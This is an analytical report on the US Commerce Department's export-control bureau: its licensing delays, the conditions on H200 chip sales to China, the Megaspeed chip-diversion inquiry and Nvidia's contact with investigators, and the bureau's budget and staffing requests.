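GAO also found that the bureau had removed license conditions without consulting the departments that wanted them. The Defense Department identified seven such licenses, for buyers in countries including China, India and Singapore. In each case the Operating Committee had already agreed to the conditions. Defense officials discovered the changes by chance while looking up old licenses as precedents for new ones.

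The bureau acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven licenses and said it had ultimately imposed conditions on the other two. It said three of the five had conditions that repeated promises the exporter had already made, and the remaining two of those five had conditions covering items or uses outside the transaction. It relied on a 2014 memo about standard license terms, but Defense officials called the memo outdated and confusing. In 2023 the bureau agreed to take such conditions to the dispute process instead of removing them. GAO doubted this would solve the problem because the seven cases had already been through that process.

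Defense came across the seven licenses by chance, so there may be others, though seven is very few among the tens of thousands the bureau handles each year. Deleting a redundant condition does no harm, but the departments disagreed about who may decide that a condition is redundant. This disagreement matters for chip licenses because the conditions often make a sale acceptable to the reviewers.

GAO recommended that the bureau give reviewers access to all relevant information, consult them before changing conditions, and agree with them on new written guidance. A fourth recommendation concerned workforce planning. Commerce accepted all four, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still lists all four as open.

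### How long a decision takes

Critics often note that, by the bureau's own figures, the average time to process an application rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 62 days in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 puts the average for calendar 2024 at 60 days. If that is right, nearly all the slowdown in the official average happened before President Trump returned to office. The bureau's current leaders had an obvious reason to publish this number, and outsiders could not easily check it because Senator Warren was still asking for the 2024 annual report in July 2026.

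Chip companies report much longer waits.

| Source | Applications covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau, fiscal 2023 | All industries | 38 days on average |
| Bureau, calendar 2024 | All industries | 60 days on average |
| Bureau, calendar 2025 | All industries | 62 days on average |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, first half of 2025 | Members' chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK | 76 days on average |
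| CSIS survey, early 2026 | 31 large exporters, mostly chip companies | 56 percent reported averages above 180 days |

These figures can all be accurate. The bureau's average covers the applications it processed during the year, so it leaves out those still pending, however old they are. If an office decides nine applications in 40 days each and leaves one more undecided all year, its average is still 40 days. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) reported applications that had been pending for one to two years. The bureau's figures also combine chips with goods as different as firearms and fracking equipment.

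The surveys probably overstate delays. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* says it reached companies through trade associations with an interest in the subject, and that frustrated companies were more likely to answer. The 76-day average comes from one of those associations. A person familiar with the bureau said that chips going to allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist, so the cases behind that average may have been unusually difficult.

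The bureau processed 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023 and about 30,500 in calendar 2025, a drop of 20 percent. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story, reported a steeper fall of roughly 25 percent in 2025 alone. The person familiar with the bureau gave two reasons: companies filed 15 percent fewer applications than in 2024, and the government shut down for 43 days, or about 12 percent of the year. If the bureau had processed nothing during the shutdown, the two together would account for the whole fall:

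1 − (0.85 × 0.88) = 0.25, or 25 percent

The shutdown probably had a smaller effect than this, because the bureau's annual report describes it as slowing reviews, not stopping them. It came in the last quarter of the year, so it can't explain the 76-day average from the first half. Bloomberg reported another cause for that period: shortly after the new administration took office, licensing officers were told to suspend all processing, and the pause was still in effect in March. Several companies told CSIS that they had given up on some sales because they couldn't predict when a license would come, so the delays may also have reduced the number of applications. The bureau's defense therefore explains much of the fall in volume, but not the long waits for chip licenses.

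### The under secretary's review

Kessler has insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every license, according to several people who spoke to Bloomberg. He has a computer system for this. His predecessors rarely got involved in individual cases. When companies complained about delays, Kessler reportedly told them to call him. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also reportedly demanded the final word often.

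The bureau handles 30,500 applications a year, or about 120 each working day. One person would need eight hours to spend four minutes on each day's applications. Kessler can't be studying them all, but an application that needs his clearance can still be held up waiting for it.

The person familiar with the bureau called the account of Lutnick's involvement false. This person agreed that the administration had taken more control of the bureau's work but denied that this had caused a backlog. A White House spokesman said the days of "rubberstamping" licenses were over. The CSIS survey gave some support to the critics. Several companies said that applications for China seemed to be held at the final stage until the bureau's leaders gave policy guidance, though they were judging from outside the bureau. Companies that sold mainly to China reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135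 for the others, but the second group had only seven companies.

Kessler's delegated powers allow this, but it makes appeals less useful to exporters. Under the regulations, the under secretary decides appeals, so a company may be appealing to the person who blocked its license. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren asked whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee were still meeting regularly.

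By contrast, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### The conditions on H200 sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, allows case-by-case review of license applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau seems to have set the TPP limit to include it.

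The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data center in Malaysia, the bureau still reviews the license application with a presumption of denial.

To qualify, the exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders and that the chips are not for military or weapons use. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers. Three other conditions go beyond what an ordinary chip license requires.

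The first is a test by an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale. The laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the tests would verify "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to confirm only technical specifications, such as processing speed, memory and links to other chips. The tests would catch an exporter who shipped a faster chip under a false label, but would not show what the buyer will do with it.

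The exporter must also list any cloud customers who will use the chips remotely if they or their parent companies are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. But the exporter has to get the names from the buyer, who may find new customers after the license is issued.

The third condition applies to models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer the weights of these models to users not named in the license unless the bureau agrees. The buyer and its customers also may not give military users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. Because the restriction is a license condition, it applies even to models that Chinese engineers trained in China, which US export law would not normally cover.

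Read literally, the condition would stop Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model it trained on H200s, because publishing them transfers them to everyone. Alibaba rents out computing power and has published many of its models, so this matters in practice. The bureau may not have intended this result, and it would have trouble proving a violation, since a model's weights don't show which chips it was trained on.

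The bureau can enforce these terms most easily before the chips leave. Afterward it can revoke the license or refuse the next one, but it can't get the chips back. The exporter also takes on legal risk by vouching for a buyer's conduct. In *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expected licenses to go to exporters "with the courage and wherewithal to apply".

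Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". At a House hearing that month, Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The conditions might keep the chips away from the Chinese military, but they address only part of his concern, because a purely civilian buyer that obeys them all still adds to China's total computing power.

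### What was approved and what was shipped

According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, the bureau approved about 879,000 chips, roughly a quarter of the number requested, from December 2025 through May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

All four companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added only after getting their licenses, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported. The list uses a different test from the bureau's definition of a military end user, so the approvals didn't necessarily break the January rule. But the Defense Department had the right to object to the licenses.

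Far fewer chips reached mainland China. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had shipped and called the quantity "trivial" (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing was also using its own import licenses. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that in August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first deliveries but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland.

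By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Beijing was counting only the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending October 25 and said it had stopped shipping there.

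The storage figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 chips is $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either most of the stored chips were not part of that quarter's sales, or the count is too high. In any case, China's import limits held back more chips than the bureau's conditions did, so those conditions have been tested little in practice.

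### The Entity List and the affiliates rule

The bureau can also tighten controls by adding companies to the Entity List. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, the interagency End-User Review Committee must vote on a proposed listing within 30 days of receiving it, unless all its members agree to wait. A department that loses the vote can appeal through the same bodies that hear license disputes.

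The bureau added 465 parties to the list in 2023 and 142 in 2025. Warren wrote in her letter that it added none between October 9, 2025, and late July 2026. She cited a Reuters report that the government had held off listing more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek, that officials considered security risks. The government also decided not to list Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer under congressional investigation. It is unclear who decided against listing the 100 companies, because Warren's letter says in one place that the bureau refused to add them and in another that the administration blocked it from doing so.

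The bureau says it has been stricter with companies already on the list. It says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses to sell to listed companies, mostly Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, an average of about 44 a month. From April through December 2025, the bureau granted 16, or fewer than two a month. Stricter licensing affects companies on the list, but not a new front company that isn't on it.

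The bureau had tried to deal with that problem through the affiliates rule, published on September 30, 2025. Until then, the restrictions on a listed company generally did not apply to its subsidiaries unless the bureau named them too. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more by one or more parties on certain government lists. A company would therefore be covered if two listed companies each owned 25 percent of it. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) puts the number of additional parties in the tens of thousands. Mast welcomed the rule because it matched the Treasury Department's approach to sanctions, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, Colleagues Commend Trump Administration's Closure of BIS Loophole*.

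Within days, China announced sweeping new limits on American access to rare-earth magnets and cited the affiliates rule as part of its justification. Bloomberg's sources said career staff had warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement, a claim the person familiar with the bureau denied. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on a one-year trade truce in October, and in November the bureau suspended the rule for a year.

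The pause in new listings began at almost the same time. The truce is a likely reason, since China had just shown how it could respond to a broader blacklist, but staff losses and the shutdown may also have contributed.

### Congress and licensing reform

Congress has already required more disclosure through a law passed in August 2025, which makes the bureau report every year on license applications involving listed parties, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). ECRA also lets the senior member of either party on the relevant committees demand license files. Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, used that power to ask about planned chip sales to China, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, an announcement from Meeks's office.

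In June 2026 Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act. The bill would create new technical advisory committees for areas including chips, AI and robotics, according to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026). Committee members would sign nondisclosure agreements and be replaced every three years, which could limit the influence of any one company's experts. The Commerce Department would have 120 days to report to Congress on a 2025 rule against AI chip smuggling.

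Several companies told CSIS that the bureau had too few staff who understood semiconductors. Outside experts could help licensing officers with difficult technical questions, but their advice won't speed up an application that is waiting for a political decision. To address delays more directly, CSIS proposed an oversight body that would check whether the bureau was meeting its existing deadlines, using a live dashboard or quarterly reports that kept the contents of applications confidential.

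## Investigations, penalties and the Megaspeed case

The bureau's investigative branch, Export Enforcement, looks for companies that ship without a license or break the terms of one. Its best-known AI chip case involves Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, and has raised questions about both the company and the bureau's leaders.

### How an investigation works

Leads come from shipping records, license files, intelligence reports, tips and exporters who report their own mistakes. When a lead looks serious, agents usually turn to the seller's records, which the EAR require exporters to keep for five years. The bureau can inspect these records or subpoena them. It has much less power over foreign buyers, so its investigations of them often begin with their American suppliers.

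Officials can also conduct end-use checks, which include pre-license checks on buyers and visits after delivery to confirm that the goods are where they should be. Both require the host government's cooperation. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, the bureau can add the buyer to its Unverified List, which makes the buyer ineligible for license exceptions. After another 60 days, the bureau can start moving the buyer to the Entity List.

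Officials who visit a data center can count its chips but can rarely tell who rents them. The bureau also has few people to make these visits. In July 2026 Kessler testified that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas, and they cover every kind of controlled item.

For an administrative penalty, the bureau generally doesn't have to prove that a company knew it was breaking the rules. It can fine the company $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Most companies settle. The bureau can also cut a company off from American exports, and if it expects an imminent violation, it can do so for 180 days without first holding a hearing.

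Criminal cases require proof that the violation was willful, and only the Justice Department can prosecute them. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. After the bureau refers a case, its agents often keep working on it under the prosecutors' direction. Prosecutors may ask the bureau to pause its own administrative case because that case could reveal evidence to a suspect too early.

### What the penalty totals measure

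The bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Kessler called the earlier level "anemic" and said many companies had treated export controls as a cost of doing business. He named three large settlements from the year before his testimony.

| Company | Penalty | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $252 million | Illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment |
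| Cadence Design Systems | $95 million | Illegal export of chip design software |
| Bosch | $36 million | Diversion of microelectronics and automotive software to a company on the Entity List |

In a joint statement in November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the rise in penalties as "an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration". Kessler, however, compared 2025 only with 2024, a low year. In April 2023, also under Biden, the bureau reached a $300 million settlement with the disk drive maker Seagate over sales to Huawei, equal to 93 percent of the 2025 total.

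Kessler also said that administrative penalties in 2026 had already reached twice the 2025 level. He was probably using a narrower count for this claim, because twice $324 million is $648 million and the three settlements he named total only $383 million.

Even a precise total of penalties would be a poor measure of how many AI chips reach China illegally. None of the three settlements involved finished AI chips. All three companies are large Western firms that have assets to lose and keep good records, so they are much easier to fine than a small trading company that can quickly close. Penalties also come years after the violation. Cadence made its illegal sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List, from 2015 to 2021. A higher total could mean more violations, better detection or tougher settlements, or just that two big cases ended in the same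 year.

Large fines can still deter violations. The $252 million that Applied Materials paid gives chipmakers a reason to check their own customers more carefully. But fines put little pressure on a buyer in Southeast Asia with no American assets.

Criminal cases relate more closely to chip smuggling. According to the joint statement, prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations of alleged semiconductor smuggling worth billions of dollars. This number also includes only what investigators found, and the government does not appear to have published an estimate of how much they missed.

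### The official account of the Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed runs data centers and rents out Nvidia chips. Before the November 2026 rule, a Singaporean company could generally buy advanced chips without a license and rent them to Chinese customers. To show a violation, investigators therefore had to prove more, for example that chips had physically gone to China or that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent.

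According to the joint statement, Commerce noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an inquiry in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, bureau agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments did not publish what the agents found in June.

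Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has since told Congress that US authorities first asked for Megaspeed-related records in late 2024, months before the broad request in May, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). This supports the official claim that the bureau took an early interest in Megaspeed.

His testimony also conflicts with the joint statement on when Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed. The two departments said Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Teter said he ordered the block in October, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Both could be right if Nvidia imposed a partial block first. If only the October date is right, Nvidia was free to keep supplying Megaspeed for about four months after the on-site check.

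Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" that it had illegally exported chips to China, and in November 2026 it said it took its duty to comply with US export law "extremely seriously", according to the Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that Singapore's police had found no offense by mid-November, but that investigations were continuing.

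### Nvidia's approach to the investigators

The joint statement did not mention Nvidia's contact with the bureau, which had become public a week earlier. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Teter had emailed the investigators to ask for information about the inquiry and told them that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The Times relied on unnamed current and former officials and other people familiar with the incident.

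Agents often talk to companies during a case, but these agents were reportedly alarmed that Teter had invoked their superior's name. Some thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia violated government procedure and might taint the investigation. The Times' sources said the case moved to the Justice Department to protect it from that risk.

The Commerce Department said it had acted "strictly by the book", according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) from Public Trust Tracker, a website that compiles news reports and official responses. The site dates the email to August 2025 and includes an unnamed Commerce official's account that is more favorable to Kessler. The official said that the staff declined to meet Teter, and that within hours of their forwarding the emails, Kessler told them to go by the book. Other unnamed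 sources said that Commerce paused its work later in 2025 at the Justice Department's request.

Teter confirmed the main facts in an interview under oath on December 2, 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he had learned that Jensen Huang and other Nvidia executives had met Megaspeed's chief executive and a lawyer for the company and discussed an investigation by Singapore's government. Teter understood that the Nvidia executives wanted him to find out what was happening. He spoke to Megaspeed's chief executive and one of its lawyers, and shortly afterward told Kessler that Nvidia had a "strange issue". Kessler directed him to the relevant enforcement officials, who told him that it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an ongoing investigation.

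Kessler's role in the contact no longer rests on anonymous sources. There is still no public evidence that Nvidia learned anything from the agents or that Kessler told them to treat Megaspeed leniently. If the Times' sources are right, officials moved the case to protect it from Nvidia's influence rather than dropping it at Nvidia's request.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further in a letter to Lutnick, alleging that the department had suspended its investigation after Nvidia's outreach and so enabled Megaspeed to keep acquiring advanced chips (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026). The timing she describes matches the press reports. But an open investigation does not stop a company from buying chips, so the pause alone would not explain any purchases Megaspeed made afterward. To stop them, the bureau needed to impose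 a license requirement, for example by adding Megaspeed to the Entity List.

Kessler should probably have told Teter to take any questions to the investigators or prosecutors without using Kessler's name. In August 2025, the month of the email, Kessler's bureau was issuing Nvidia's licenses to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia's lawyer could therefore discuss an investigation of a major customer with an official who had power over billions of dollars of Nvidia's sales. Even if Kessler behaved properly, agents could reasonably wonder what he wanted them to do.

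### Treasury and Commerce disagree over the Entity List

On November 13, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months". "But Commerce has the pen," he told CNBC (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). He declined to discuss a reported confrontation with Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment.

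The End-User Review Committee adds companies to the list by majority vote, according to a December 2024 rule on govinfo, so Commerce does not formally have the final say. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the committee's members as Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", Treasury. The trade representative is not a member.

If Treasury had a vote, the three departments Bessent named (Treasury, State and Defense) would have held three of the five votes, enough to list Megaspeed over Commerce's objection. Without Treasury, State and Defense would have held two of four votes and would also have needed Energy's. Energy's position is not public, and neither is whether the committee ever voted.

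But Commerce chairs the committee, and the 30-day deadline for a vote starts when the chair circulates a proposal. Commerce also publishes the rule that puts a listing into effect. A chair who was slow to do either could delay a listing without winning a vote. Bessent's phrase therefore fairly described Commerce's practical power, though his colleagues had formal ways to press the matter. The president can also settle a months-long dispute between cabinet secretaries.

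Treasury may also have been able to impose financial sanctions, which can cut a foreign company off from American banks. Officials would have needed a sanctions program that applied to Megaspeed, and the consequences could have been much more severe than those of an export restriction.

According to Public Trust Tracker, President Trump said on November 16 that Lutnick "might have delayed it". Lutnick reportedly argued inside the administration that new restrictions on China would aggravate the trade war. That argument fits the bureau's wider pause in new listings, which began around the time of the trade truce with Beijing. The bureau may therefore have held back on Megaspeed because of the truce rather than as a favor to Nvidia, although both could have played a part.

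### The listing and the December charges

On November 23, ten days after Bessent's interview, the bureau announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Revell (2026) reported the decision that day in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. The listing covers everything subject to US export law. Any one department on the committee can block the companies' removal, which requires a unanimous vote.

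The bureau listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out that the bureau did not state that they had diverted chips.

On December 8, prosecutors in New York announced a new indictment in a case they had first brought in March, when they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the indictment accuses Shuwei Shao of conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others to divert servers containing Nvidia technology to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

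Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, reported that Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum sentence of 30 years. Prosecutors allege that he financed purchases for Megaspeed, helped coordinate shipments to China and concealed who the orders were for. The Justice Department describes Shao and Chang as fugitives, and Liaw is awaiting trial. No jury has tested the allegations, and Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants.

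The charges weaken the theory that moving the case to the Justice Department was meant to bury it. Attorney General Todd Blanche said his department had been investigating the alleged violations with Commerce and the FBI for more than a year. The indictment does not explain why the bureau waited so long to restrict Megaspeed's purchases.

The Justice Department subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in the case and has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*.

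### The limits of the bureau's capacity

The bureau's early work on Megaspeed was fairly good. It noticed the company without prompting from the press or Congress, got records from the supplier and persuaded a foreign government to help with an on-site check. But the check came at least five months after the inquiry opened, and possibly more than a year after. Kessler testified that his enforcement officials were "overburdened, with more cases and leads than they can handle", and asked Congress to more than double their number. Staff shortages may have slowed this stage, although officials have not said so.

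The bureau also depended on what Nvidia knew. Teter testified that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure raised no serious concerns when Nvidia considered it as a customer, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026). Ownership was one of the main factors in whether a sale needed a license, so an investigator who asked for Nvidia's records could see its transactions without learning whether they were legal. Teter also said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling.

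With more agents, the bureau could have visited more sites and traced ownership itself, but it would still have needed help from other governments, which need help in return. Singapore asked Washington for help with its own investigation in September 2025 and said it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. American prosecutors may have had good reasons to keep evidence secret, but the bureau can't station enough officials abroad to work without local police.

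### Decisions that more agents could not have changed

The bureau took 17 months after the June 2025 check to list Megaspeed. Staff shortages are a poor explanation for most of that delay. To list a company, the bureau needs specific facts that give it reasonable cause to believe the company poses a significant risk, but it does not have to prove a crime. Nvidia had decided to stop selling to Megaspeed by October 2025 at the latest. If Bessent is right, other departments also considered the evidence sufficient for months.

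Officials sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect. That reason was weak here, because agents had already visited Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive. Prosecutors might have asked for a delay to protect another part of the case, but neither department has said so.

The most likely explanation is a decision by political appointees, though it is unclear who made it or why. The bureau then announced the listing within two weeks of Bessent's public criticism, while Congress and the press were investigating Megaspeed. New evidence may have arrived in those two weeks, but the timing suggests that political pressure mattered more.

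Other accounts also describe close political control. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), some former Commerce officials alleged "micromanaging" and failures to act on evidence of chip smuggling during Lutnick's tenure. The Times reported that when officials asked Oracle to cancel a $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent, Kessler conveyed Lutnick's objections. According to Rogelberg's summary of that report, cancellation would have stopped a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and Lutnick said he didn't understand the rush. Elected governments are entitled to weigh trade against security, and ECRA requires the bureau to consider economic costs. But when political appointees do this case by case and in private, investigators can't tell whether a case stalled because their evidence was too weak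 or because pursuing it conflicted with trade goals.

Congress is still investigating. The Republican chairmen of two House committees released the full transcript of Teter's interview on December 7. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), they questioned whether Nvidia had basic export compliance systems and whether Huang had the company act improperly on Megaspeed's behalf. They called for further investigation but announced no finding that Nvidia or the bureau had broken the law. Huang has said he believes Nvidia complied with every export control. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reported that the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means Committees have opened their own inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia.

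Lutnick has agreed to testify voluntarily at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Department of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Will Appear Before the Senate* (2026). Senators can ask him when another department first proposed listing Megaspeed, whether the committee voted, and who decided to wait.

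## Staff, budget and workload

In April 2026 the bureau asked Congress for $450 million for the next fiscal year, nearly twice its current budget. The increase is the largest it has ever sought and includes Kessler's plan to more than double the enforcement staff. At the time of the request, the bureau's total staff was about a fifth smaller than in 2024.

### Money, positions and people

Published figures on the bureau's size measure different things. An appropriation is the money Congress provides for a fiscal year, which begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year. Funded positions are jobs the bureau has money to fill, and some are always vacant. Head count is the number of people who actually work there.

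| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Funded positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About $93 million | 403 |
| 2022 | $163 million, including $22 million in one-time Ukraine money | — |
| 2024 | About $190 million | 585 |
| 2025 | $191 million, before the White House withheld about $20 million | — |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | — |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | About 629 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | 1,077 |

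GAO found that the bureau's annual funding grew by $97 million, or 104 percent, between 2013 and 2024, which implies an increase from about $93 million to about $190 million. After inflation, the growth was 52 percent. About $58 million of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, and the bureau spent it mainly on export controls against Russia and on its new office for technology supply chains. That office got 104 of the 182 positions added since 2013.

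Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247 over the same period. Export Administration, the rule-writing and licensing unit, grew from 217 to 218.

Its workload grew much faster. The bureau processed 53 percent more license applications in 2023 than in 2013 and added two and a half times as many parties to the Entity List. In 2020 it also took over licensing for many firearms from the State Department. Some work declined, including product classification requests, which fell by a third. GAO cautions that these counts do not measure how long each task takes. Even so, the bureau wrote its first AI chip rules with roughly as many rule-writing and licensing positions as it had a decade earlier.

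In March 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget said it would block about $20 million of the bureau's funds, more than a tenth of its budget, according to a senator quoted by Axios. By May the administration was asking for a 59 percent increase for fiscal 2026, to $303 million. According to Axios, Kessler told lawmakers that the money would pay for nearly 200 more agents, raise the number of export control officers overseas from 12 to 30, and provide $6 million for engineers and other technical experts.

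House appropriators proposed the full $112 million increase the bureau wanted (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025). Senate appropriators proposed a total budget of $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). Congress settled on $235 million, an increase of $44 million.

### What the 2027 request would buy

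The request is for $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Easterling (2026), in *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*, described all 1,077 as new. That is almost certainly a mistake. Kessler testified that enforcement would grow from 299 positions to 669, an increase of 370, and that Export Administration would gain 38 engineers and technical experts. Easterling lists another 40 positions for tariff investigations. Subtracting these from 1,077 gives the number of existing positions:

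1,077 − 370 − 38 − 40 = 629

The figure of 1,077 positions appears to be the total, not the number of new positions. If all 1,077 were new, the published breakdown would not account for more than 600 of them. A base of 629 also fits well with the 585 positions of 2024, because enforcement alone has added 52 since then. Torres (2026) likewise treats 1,077 as the total in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

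By Kessler's figures, the enforcement budget would rise by $179 million, from $122 million to $301 million, which is 83 percent of the total increase of $215 million. Torres puts the enforcement total at about $255 million, perhaps because the two count shared costs differently. The 370 new positions are for 290 agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 23 support specialists. The number of enforcement officials overseas would rise from 25 to 65.

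The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* notes that almost none of the increase is for licensing support. The 38 engineers would join the licensing unit but would mainly help enforcement. To prosecute someone for smuggling a chip, the government needs an expert who can establish that the chip required a license and explain why in court. The 40 tariff positions also belong to the licensing unit. An exporter waiting for a decision on an ordinary application would therefore get little help from the largest budget in the bureau's history.

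According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), the 290 agents and 23 support specialists would cost nearly $152 million, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the agents would pay for themselves through fines, which he predicted would bring in "way, way more revenue". The bureau's penalties came to about twice that cost in 2025 but about a tenth of it in 2024. Revenue that uneven is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. Fines are also a poor measure of an agent's value, because breaking up a small smuggling ring may produce none.

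### What Congress has done with it

The House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with the full $450 million by 32 votes to 28 on May 13, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft dated November 12, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), provides $414.2 million.

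The Senate amount is $179.2 million above the 2026 budget, almost exactly the increase Kessler wants for enforcement alone. The bill does not divide the money among the bureau's units, so the match may be a coincidence. If the senators meant the increase only for enforcement, the engineers and tariff investigators would get none of it.

Both bills would let the bureau spend part of the money after the fiscal year ends, with no deadline. The Senate draft allows this for $94 million, and the House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) allows it for $180 million. The flexibility is useful because the bureau would struggle to hire and train hundreds of agents within a year.

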